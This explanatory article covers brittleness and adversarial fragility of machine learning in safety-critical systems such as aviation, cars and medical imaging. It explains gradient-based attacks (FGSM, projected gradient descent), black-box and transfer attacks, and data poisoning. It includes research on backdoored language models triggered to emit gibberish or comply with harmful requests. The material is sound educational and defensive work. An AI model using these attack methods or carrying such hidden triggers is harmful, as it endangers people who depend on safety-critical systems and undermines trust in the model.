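# Brittleness and Adversarial Fragility of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems

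## Learned systems, safety-critical functions and two kinds of failure

Brittleness and adversarial fragility are two ways in which a machine-learning system that scores well on tests can fail in use. A brittle system loses much of its performance when conditions change modestly without anyone intending harm, such as when dusk falls or a hospital buys a different scanner. Adversarial fragility is a similar loss of performance when an opponent chooses the change to cause an error, sometimes a change too small for a person to see. Both kinds of failure matter most where a wrong output can injure someone. Engineers already use learned components in cars, drones and medical imaging, and some are trying to use them in aircraft control. Aviation rules limit how often a function may fail in numbers per flight hour, which gives the other fields a useful benchmark.

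### How developers fit and score a model

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer fits to example data. Most learned models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units and can have millions or billions of parameters.

In supervised learning, a very common approach, people first label each example with the right answer, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle" for a photograph. A loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The training algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which describes practice at the end of 2024, points out that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even zero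 loss on the training data would not guarantee correct answers on new images. Statisticians can prove bounds on the loss on new data, but the proofs rest on assumptions that real deployments violate.

A model can do well on its training data partly by memorising them, so developers hold back some examples as test data. The model's clean accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right when they are unaltered.

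Clean accuracy is an average that weights every test example equally. If one photograph in a hundred shows a person pushing a bicycle, a model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right still scores 99 percent. Training also optimizes an average, so it favors common cases. According to the National Academies committee, learning algorithms give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

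The average also covers only one kind of data. Developers often collect a single body of data and split it, so the training and test examples share the same cameras, seasons and places. The test may then not reveal that a system relies on an irrelevant feature. In one of the committee's examples, a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It would score well on a test set in which the bears also appeared in snow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the simpler example of a classifier that cannot identify a fish because it was trained only on cats and dogs.

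### Three accuracies from ten photographs

An invented example helps distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse. Suppose a model classifies photographs taken from a landing aircraft as "runway clear" or "runway blocked". Its developers test it on ten photographs taken at noon, then on photographs of the same ten scenes at dusk. Finally, they let an opponent who knows the model alter the noon photographs to cause wrong answers, changing the brightness of each pixel by at most 2 percent.

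| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, unaltered | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Same scenes at dusk | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| Noon, worst allowed change | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 20% |

A threat model is a description of what the opponent knows, wants and may change. The 2 percent limit is its perturbation budget, written ε. Let f be the model, x a noon photograph, x′ the dusk photograph of the same scene, y the right answer and δ an alteration. A photograph counts as right in the first row if f(x) = y, in the second if f(x′) = y, and in the third only if f(x + δ) = y for every δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Size here means the largest change to any one pixel.

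Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the photograph unchanged (δ = 0) is one of the allowed alterations. The dusk score has no such fixed relation to the other two. The model gets photograph 6 wrong at dusk, but no 2 percent alteration fools it. Photographs 2 to 5 and 7 show the reverse, since the model gets them right at dusk but can be fooled on each by a 2 percent alteration. A good score in one row is therefore poor evidence about another. The third row is still an average over photographs, with the worst alteration chosen for each.

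Testers usually cannot try every δ, so they run a particular attack, which is a method of searching for a harmful alteration. They then report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under that attack. A better search might have caused more errors, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Brittleness and adversarial fragility

Brittleness is a large loss of performance when conditions change modestly and nobody chose the change to cause harm. The fall from 90 to 60 percent at dusk is an example. The change from noon to dusk is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions the training data came from and the conditions of use. Adversarial fragility is a large loss of performance under changes that an opponent chose in order to cause an error, as in the fall from 90 to 20 percent.

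Drone racing provides a real example of brittleness without an opponent tampering with the system's inputs. Researchers trained a drone's policy (a rule that chooses an action from what the system observes) by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward, usually in simulation. The drone beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. The National Academies committee reports that when the track changed slightly, human champions won easily because the policy's training did not carry over to the new course.

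The committee's picture of a school bus fits only the definition of adversarial fragility. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labels the original correctly. When a faint pattern is added across many pixels, the network labels the picture an ostrich, although the two versions look identical to a person. Someone computed the pattern to push the picture across the boundary the network had learned between buses and ostriches, while the bus, the camera and the weather stayed the same.

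The two terms differ in who chose the change and why, so the same image can fall under either. Rotating a medical scan can be enough to cause a wrong diagnosis. This is brittleness if the scan is rotated because the patient lay crookedly, and adversarial fragility if a fraudster rotated it on purpose. The difference matters when an engineer tries to estimate the risk. Observers can estimate how often dusk occurs or patients lie crookedly, but an attack happens when somebody decides to make one, and records of natural conditions don't help predict that.

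### Safety-critical functions

The National Academies committee calls an engineered system safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and train control systems all qualify. None of them is perfectly safe, so engineers estimate how often each possible harm would occur and how severe it would be, then design the system to keep the risk at a level society tolerates. In commercial jet aviation, the fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

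Aviation has used "safety-critical" more narrowly. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of transport aeroplanes, a safety-critical function is one whose failure when required would be catastrophic. A failure condition is a harmful or potentially harmful state caused by failures or errors. The guidance grades these conditions by the severity of their effects, and those with worse effects must be rarer.

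| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit on average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Design assurance level (DAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
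| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probability is an average per flight hour. It is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes are expected to fly. Manufacturers do not have to prove the figure for minor conditions.

The 10⁻⁹ in the last row goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system-related catastrophes. They then assumed at most a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ each. The figure therefore rests on rough estimates, and it is so small that flight testing alone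 could hardly confirm it.

In addition to meeting the number, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. It treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same neural network processing the same image would probably fail together, so a designer could not count them as separate safeguards without evidence that they fail independently.

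The letters in the last column are levels of development assurance, the planned and systematic work manufacturers do to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. Probabilities suit hardware that breaks at random, but software fails because of such mistakes, and complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively. The work is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. The A-to-E scale comes from industry guidelines that the FAA recognises, chiefly ARP 4754 for aircraft and systems and DO-178 for software. *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, distinguishes the level of a function from the level of the software or hardware item that helps to carry it out. Both levels grade the development work, so level A is not a measured failure rate.

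The table does not cover deliberate attacks. Safety assessments consider external events such as gusts, icing and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", and EASA makes the same exclusion. Separate standards cover airworthiness security. The probability limits therefore apply to a runway detector that fails at dusk, but one that fails only when an attacker alters pixels has no obvious place in the table, even if the resulting crash would be the same.

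### Where learned components sit

Learned components do three main jobs in physical systems. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where the road is, whether an object is a cyclist, or whether a scan shows a tumour. Prediction estimates what will happen next, such as where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. The third job is choosing actions, from planning a route to moving the controls, and designers can use a learned policy, conventional control methods or a mixture for this. A typical self-driving architecture in the National Academies study has eight computer-vision components in perception alone.

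Errors early in this chain can affect the later stages. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The perception system kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and the car began to brake late. Nobody had tampered with the car or tried to deceive it, and the National Academies committee cites the crash as a case in which a perception error had fatal consequences.

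The committee states that learned components currently fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Many existing safety standards do not address machine learning directly, and some forbid certain uses of it. Part of the difficulty is that engineers can check a conventional component against a written description of what it should do, whereas the specification of a learned component is in effect its training examples, which cannot cover every possible input.

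To show the size of the gap, the National Academies committee compares an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that it treats as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and counts errors per photograph, whereas the baseline counts failures per hour. A camera taking ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour, but consecutive pictures look alike, so mistakes come in runs, and many wrong labels would not affect where the vehicle goes. Still, a better conversion is unlikely to close a gap of seven orders of magnitude by itself, and the committee is right to conclude that engineers have to build systems that stay safe when the learned part is wrong, for example by adding radar or a fault detector.

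The committee recommends no longer judging the learned part by its average performance alone. Designers would divide the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the system is meant to work, into scenarios such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. Each scenario would have its own data and error limit, with stricter limits where a mistake would do more harm, and a separate team would collect the verification data. Successes in an easy scenario could then no longer offset failures in a rare, dangerous one.

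The catalogue cannot include what its designers failed to imagine, so the committee also wants each component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can test such a detector only on kinds of unfamiliar input they already know about, and they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble those the component will encounter.

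## Adversarial examples: what they are and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, AlexNet labelled an altered image of a school bus as an ostrich. An attacker can find such an alteration using much the same mathematics that trained the model, but adjusting the input instead of the parameters.

### The formal definition

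Take a model f and an input x that it classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y, where y is the true label. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it meets these conditions:

- The change is within the budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- The model's answer is wrong: f(x′) ≠ y.
- The true label of x′ is still y.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong answer t, so f(x′) must equal t. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also starts from a correctly classified image. This excludes cases like photograph 10 in the runway example, which the model got wrong before anyone altered it.

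The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. A computer stores a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Here each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The L∞ norm, pronounced "L-infinity", is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original list and the changed one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

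The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest step is 1/255. Changing all 150,528 numbers by that step gives an L∞ size of about 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.5. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both. The change to the whole image is therefore much smaller than the change to one number in L∞, but larger in L2. A robust accuracy means little unless the tester states both the norm and ε.

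Two attackers with the same budget may have different goals. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, distinguishes attempts to evade a system from attempts to make it unusable. Someone attacking a runway detector might want it to miss an obstacle, or to raise so many false alarms that crews stop using it.

### From spam filters to the panda

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied spam in *Adversarial Classification*. Spammers were inserting innocent words into their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. The filter scored each word by how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, then added the scores. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to every alteration and computed the lowest-cost set that would bring a message under the filter's threshold. Their spammer gave up if the cost exceeded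 the gain, since a message altered too heavily no longer sells anything. The modern definition is similar, but it measures the size of the alteration with a norm instead of a cost.

The spammer in that study knew the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and studied opponents who have to reverse-engineer the filter first.

Early attacks of this kind worked on linear filters, which add up weighted features, and on some closely related models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2017; first published in 2013) extended them to neural networks and other nonlinear models. Its realistic test used a detector of malicious PDF files that counted about a hundred structural keywords. Removing objects from a PDF can corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost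 always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust in the same test because the attack's search was weak. The attack followed the slope of the detector's score, which was almost zero for most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack succeeded far more often.

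In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and produced the ostrich pictures. They looked for the smallest change r, measured in L2, that could be added to an image x to make the network f assign a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel in the valid range. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimisation method that balanced the size of the change against the loss for label l. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried on every network. On 64 images the average distortion was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

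They also compared these alterations with random noise on handwritten digits. A model still classified 51 percent of the digits correctly when the noise was strong enough to make them hardly readable, but computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which changed the classification by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from panda to gibbon. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the photograph, the pattern and their sum in three panels. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most ε = 0.007 on the network's internal scale, equivalent to the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The method took much less computation than the 2013 search because it needed only one calculation per picture.

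### The fast gradient sign method

Training computes how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Goodfellow and colleagues instead held the parameters θ fixed and computed how the loss L changes as each number in the input x changes. These slopes form the gradient, g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes them all in one backward pass through the network.

For a small alteration δ, the loss is approximately

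L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants this to be as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term depends on only one δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise them separately. Where the slope is positive, the attacker raises the number by the full ε. Where it is negative, the attacker lowers it by ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

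After the step, the attacker clips any pixel value that has left the valid range. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows that in a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the wanted label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Under an L2 budget, the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes the most influential pixels the most.

The approximation is exact for the score of a linear model, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model has 150,528 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255. Matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight adds 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. That is negligible for one input, but all the contributions point the same way:

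150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Models commonly convert a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this example, changing each number in the photograph by at most one brightness step raises the score for "runway clear" from −2.95 to 2.95, which raises its probability from 5 percent to 95 percent.

Now suppose the sign of each change is random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

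√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The chosen change is about 388 times as effective as the random one, although both are the same size in L∞ and L2. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor way to judge how it will do against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly, but other researchers explain the vulnerability differently.

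On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, their method raised the error rate to 99.9 percent for a simple linear classifier and 89.4 percent for a more complex network. A quarter of the brightness range is a large budget, but they justified it by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. For ImageNet photographs, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63 to 69 percent for ε between 2 and 32 brightness steps. The small gain from a budget sixteen times as large suggests that one long step uses a large budget inefficiently. The slopes at x describe the loss accurately only near x, and a long step can go beyond that region.

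### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, a standard attack. With step size α, it repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Π projects the input back to the nearest point within the budget. For L∞, this means clipping each number to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. The method is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximizing the loss.

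Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 out of 255, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If its slope stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108 because the projection cancels every further step. If changes to other pixels turn the slope negative when the value reaches 106, the next step takes it back to 104. The one-step method would have gone straight to 108. Taking more short steps usually finds a more damaging combination of changes, but each step requires a backward pass.

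The search can still stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss even though an input with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of ten images, five from each of two standard datasets. The searches ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

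They acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could exist that the search never finds. A model that withstands projected gradient descent has therefore passed a demanding test, but this does not prove that it is safe within the budget. Later test suites such as AutoAttack combine several kinds of search to reduce the chance of missing an adversarial example. Mathematicians still study the one-step method. *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence* (Bungert, Higham and Thesing, 2026) describes work by Weigand, Roith and Burger that treats it as a discrete approximation to a continuous path.

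### Attacks without the model's parameters

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, which are needed to compute a gradient by backpropagation. An attacker without them may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes attackers who receive a numerical score from those who learn only whether the model classifies a file as malicious.

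An attacker can estimate the gradient from the score alone. The attacker submits x, raises one input number by a small amount h, submits the changed input and divides the change in the score by h. Estimating one full gradient this way for the example photograph would take 150,529 queries. Changing many numbers at once in random directions and averaging the results takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate.

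If the model returns only labels, most small changes to an image leave the output unchanged. The attacker can instead start with a very different image that already gets the wrong answer and blend it step by step with the original until the answer is about to change. This point is on the model's decision boundary, the border between two answers. The attacker can then move along the boundary to look for a point closer to the original.

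Another approach needs few queries or none. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it, attacks the substitute with the gradient methods above, and uses the resulting inputs against the real target. This works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between two small networks for handwritten digits. Examples computed for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3 percent of the time, and examples computed for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6 percent of the time. Random noise fooled neither network, even though it was stronger than the adversarial changes.

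In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained the substitute on only 100 files, labelled by querying the target detector. Their attack succeeded almost as often as one with full knowledge of the detector. The results were similar when they used the files' true labels instead of querying the detector. This matters for components inside aircraft or cars, which outsiders may be unable to query.

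Hiding a model's parameters makes attacks less reliable, but these results don't justify assuming that it prevents them. Biggio and Roli add that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker knows something useful. For an image classifier, this includes what task it performs, roughly what pictures its developers used, and that its inputs are pixels. An attack can still fail because the attacker knows too little. For example, an attacker who doesn't know that a malware detector analyzes a program's behavior might add code that never runs, which would not change the detector's output.

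### Hard cases for the definition

Attack software does not check that an input's true label stays the same. Testers usually choose an ε that they consider too small to alter the input's meaning, but larger changes can alter the true label. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier read it as a "7". The plain search produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7. When they added the term that favours typical members of the other class, the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. A person might reasonably call that image a 7, in which case the classifier has not made a mistake.

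In a safety-critical system, whether a classifier's output is correct usually depends on the world, not on how the image looks. Suppose an attacker edits a camera image to erase a truck from a runway, and the classifier outputs "runway clear". That is a fair description of the edited image, and a pilot looking at it would be misled too. The output is still dangerously wrong because the truck is still on the runway. A better classifier would not help, so the engineers would have to protect the link from the camera or use another sensor.

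Some changes exceed the budget and still look harmless. Raising every pixel value in a photograph by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale makes it only a little brighter, but this is more than three times a typical L∞ budget of 8/255. A printed sticker that covers a small area can also exceed the budget if its colours are very different from those underneath. If either change causes an error, the model has failed, but robust accuracy at the smaller budget does not measure such failures.

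Pixel distance is a poor way to limit rotations. When a photograph of white markings on dark asphalt is rotated by two degrees, some pixels along the edges go from nearly black to nearly white. The L∞ size of the change is therefore close to 1, and a budget that large would let an attacker substitute almost any other picture. Szegedy and colleagues similarly observed that images of an object from different viewpoints are far apart in pixel space but have the same label. Limiting the angle makes more sense for rotation. A tester can then try angles up to five degrees in small steps, without using gradients.

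The norms are popular because they make the search and its mathematics manageable. Mądry and colleagues used L∞ as a stand-in for visual similarity and called for more comprehensive measures. A test limited to small-norm changes is most informative when an attacker can alter the digital input directly. It covers only some of the changes someone could make to the scene in front of a camera.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

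All the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which change the inputs a model receives in use but not the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, so the developers train a faulty model. Some poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular phrase or a small mark in a picture.

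An evasion attacker needs to influence the input while the model is in use and must find an existing weakness. A backdoor attacker needs access to the data before training, but can then choose the trigger and needs no gradient later. Ordinary test data are unlikely to contain the trigger, so clean accuracy can remain high. Robust accuracy may not reveal the backdoor either if the trigger changes the input by more than the tested budget.

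The amount of poisoned data can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training data and repeated each set-up three times, which gave 72 models in total.

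Poisoning with 100 documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up about 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 percent for the smallest, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share. Many earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

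The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for cameras, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and a language model trained on public web pages is much more exposed than a runway detector trained on images its developers collected themselves. Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model to make it comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean data weakened the effect only slowly.

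## Why learned models can be fooled: the rival explanations

More than a decade after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks, researchers still disagree about why they exist (Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*). The proposed causes include the near-linearity of networks, faint patterns in the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, too little data or too few parameters, and the way networks store features. The disagreement matters in practice because more data would help if the cause were a shortage of data, but would not stop a model from relying on faint patterns that the data really contain.

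### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks share a weakness of linear models, in which tiny changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output. In their view, networks are nearly linear because designers choose components that are easy to train. The rectified linear unit, for example, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input unchanged. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

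Their main evidence was that an attack computed from a single linear approximation fooled many kinds of network. Truly linear models failed too, including one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate but got 99 percent wrong after a one-step attack with ε = 0.25. The account would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that approximate the same linear function would fail under the same alterations.

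However, many inputs alone do not make a linear model fragile, because the evidence for the right answer can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a model distinguishes all-white from all-black pictures by adding up 150,528 brightness values, measured from mid-grey, with a weight of 0.01 on each. A white picture scores 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 753. Changing every value by one brightness step shifts that score by only 5.9, which was enough to reverse the answer in the earlier runway calculation. More generally, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that a small change can fool a linear classifier if the score |w·x| is small compared with the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. A small change can also fool the classifier at larger scores if the learned weights point in a very different direction from those of the true rule.

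The linear account therefore needs a further reason why training produces such weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the linear account "currently generally accepted" but proposed a different one. In their account, the learned boundary tilts until it passes close to the data, even where a more distant boundary would separate the classes equally well.

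Recent evidence on nonlinearity is indirect. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varied how sharply the nonlinear function in each unit bends in networks trained on adversarial examples. Robust accuracy rose with curvature, peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and then fell. If near-linearity were the only problem, more curvature should have kept helping. But the researchers attribute the decline to curvature's effect on training, and they ran each setting only once.

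### Predictive features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause lies in the data. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny change to the input can reverse them, a model will learn them and an attacker can exploit them.

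They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change: E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, with the minimum taken over all δ in the budget.

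E stands for the average over the data. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every input. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack its average falls to −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature.

To test whether real images contain such features, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes:

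1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the training photographs.
2. For each photograph they picked a target class, either at random or by moving one place down a fixed list, so that every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
3. They altered the photograph very slightly until the classifier gave the target class.
4. They labelled the altered photograph with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

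The new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The new network still did far better than guessing, which would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got similar results. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

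| Training set | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, repeated 2026 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels from the fixed list | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. In that training set, every picture that looks like a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from how the cats look would call an ordinary cat a deer. A network that answers "cat" must instead have learned from the faint alterations added to the bird pictures, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary cat pictures.

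The account also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-list set. Attacks computed on the original classifier more often fooled the designs that had learned more from that set.

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They built a new version of each picture by starting from an unrelated photograph and altering it until it produced the same internal activity as the original in an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these new pictures gave a partly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model's robust accuracy was 42.2 percent at ε = 3/255, against 3.7 percent for a model trained on ordinary photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use such results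 to argue that the network design or training algorithm alone can't explain the fragility, since both stayed the same while the data changed.

The improvement disappeared under a stronger attack. At ε = 8/255, the model's robust accuracy was 2.0 percent, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 percent. Crawford and colleagues found that the model had returned to using non-robust features, apparently because the new images still contained them. The experiment shows that data influence robustness, but it does not give a practical way to make a network robust.

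### Bugs as well as features

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine the work and published six comments with replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt to reproduce them failed. The commenters disagreed more about what the results meant.

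In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the altered pictures also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear model using only provably robust features. With random target labels, it scored 23.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so some of the original result probably came from such traces. With the fixed list, it scored 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the fixed-list result.

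Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that appear to contain no useful features. His search looked for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. It minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the target network, t the wanted wrong label, y the true label and the fᵢ are the other ten networks. The attack fooled its target 98.6 percent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent transferred 52.1 percent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-list experiment with his own examples, the new network classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned the visible pictures with their shifted labels.

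He also constructed a task with no faint predictive patterns. A network had to tell black squares from white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10 percent of the labels wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of its 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from memorising wrong labels.

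Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that do, and Nakkiran's results do not contradict this.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature should not count as truly useful if it helps only one kind of training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures made from non-robust features, using supervised learning and three methods that learn from unlabelled images. They measured each network's accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. In the worst case the share was 31 percent, against 79 percent for pictures made from robust features. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods. These results suggest that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to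 the training method, which weakens the claim that they are general properties of images. However, most classifiers that attackers face use supervised learning and can still depend on these features.

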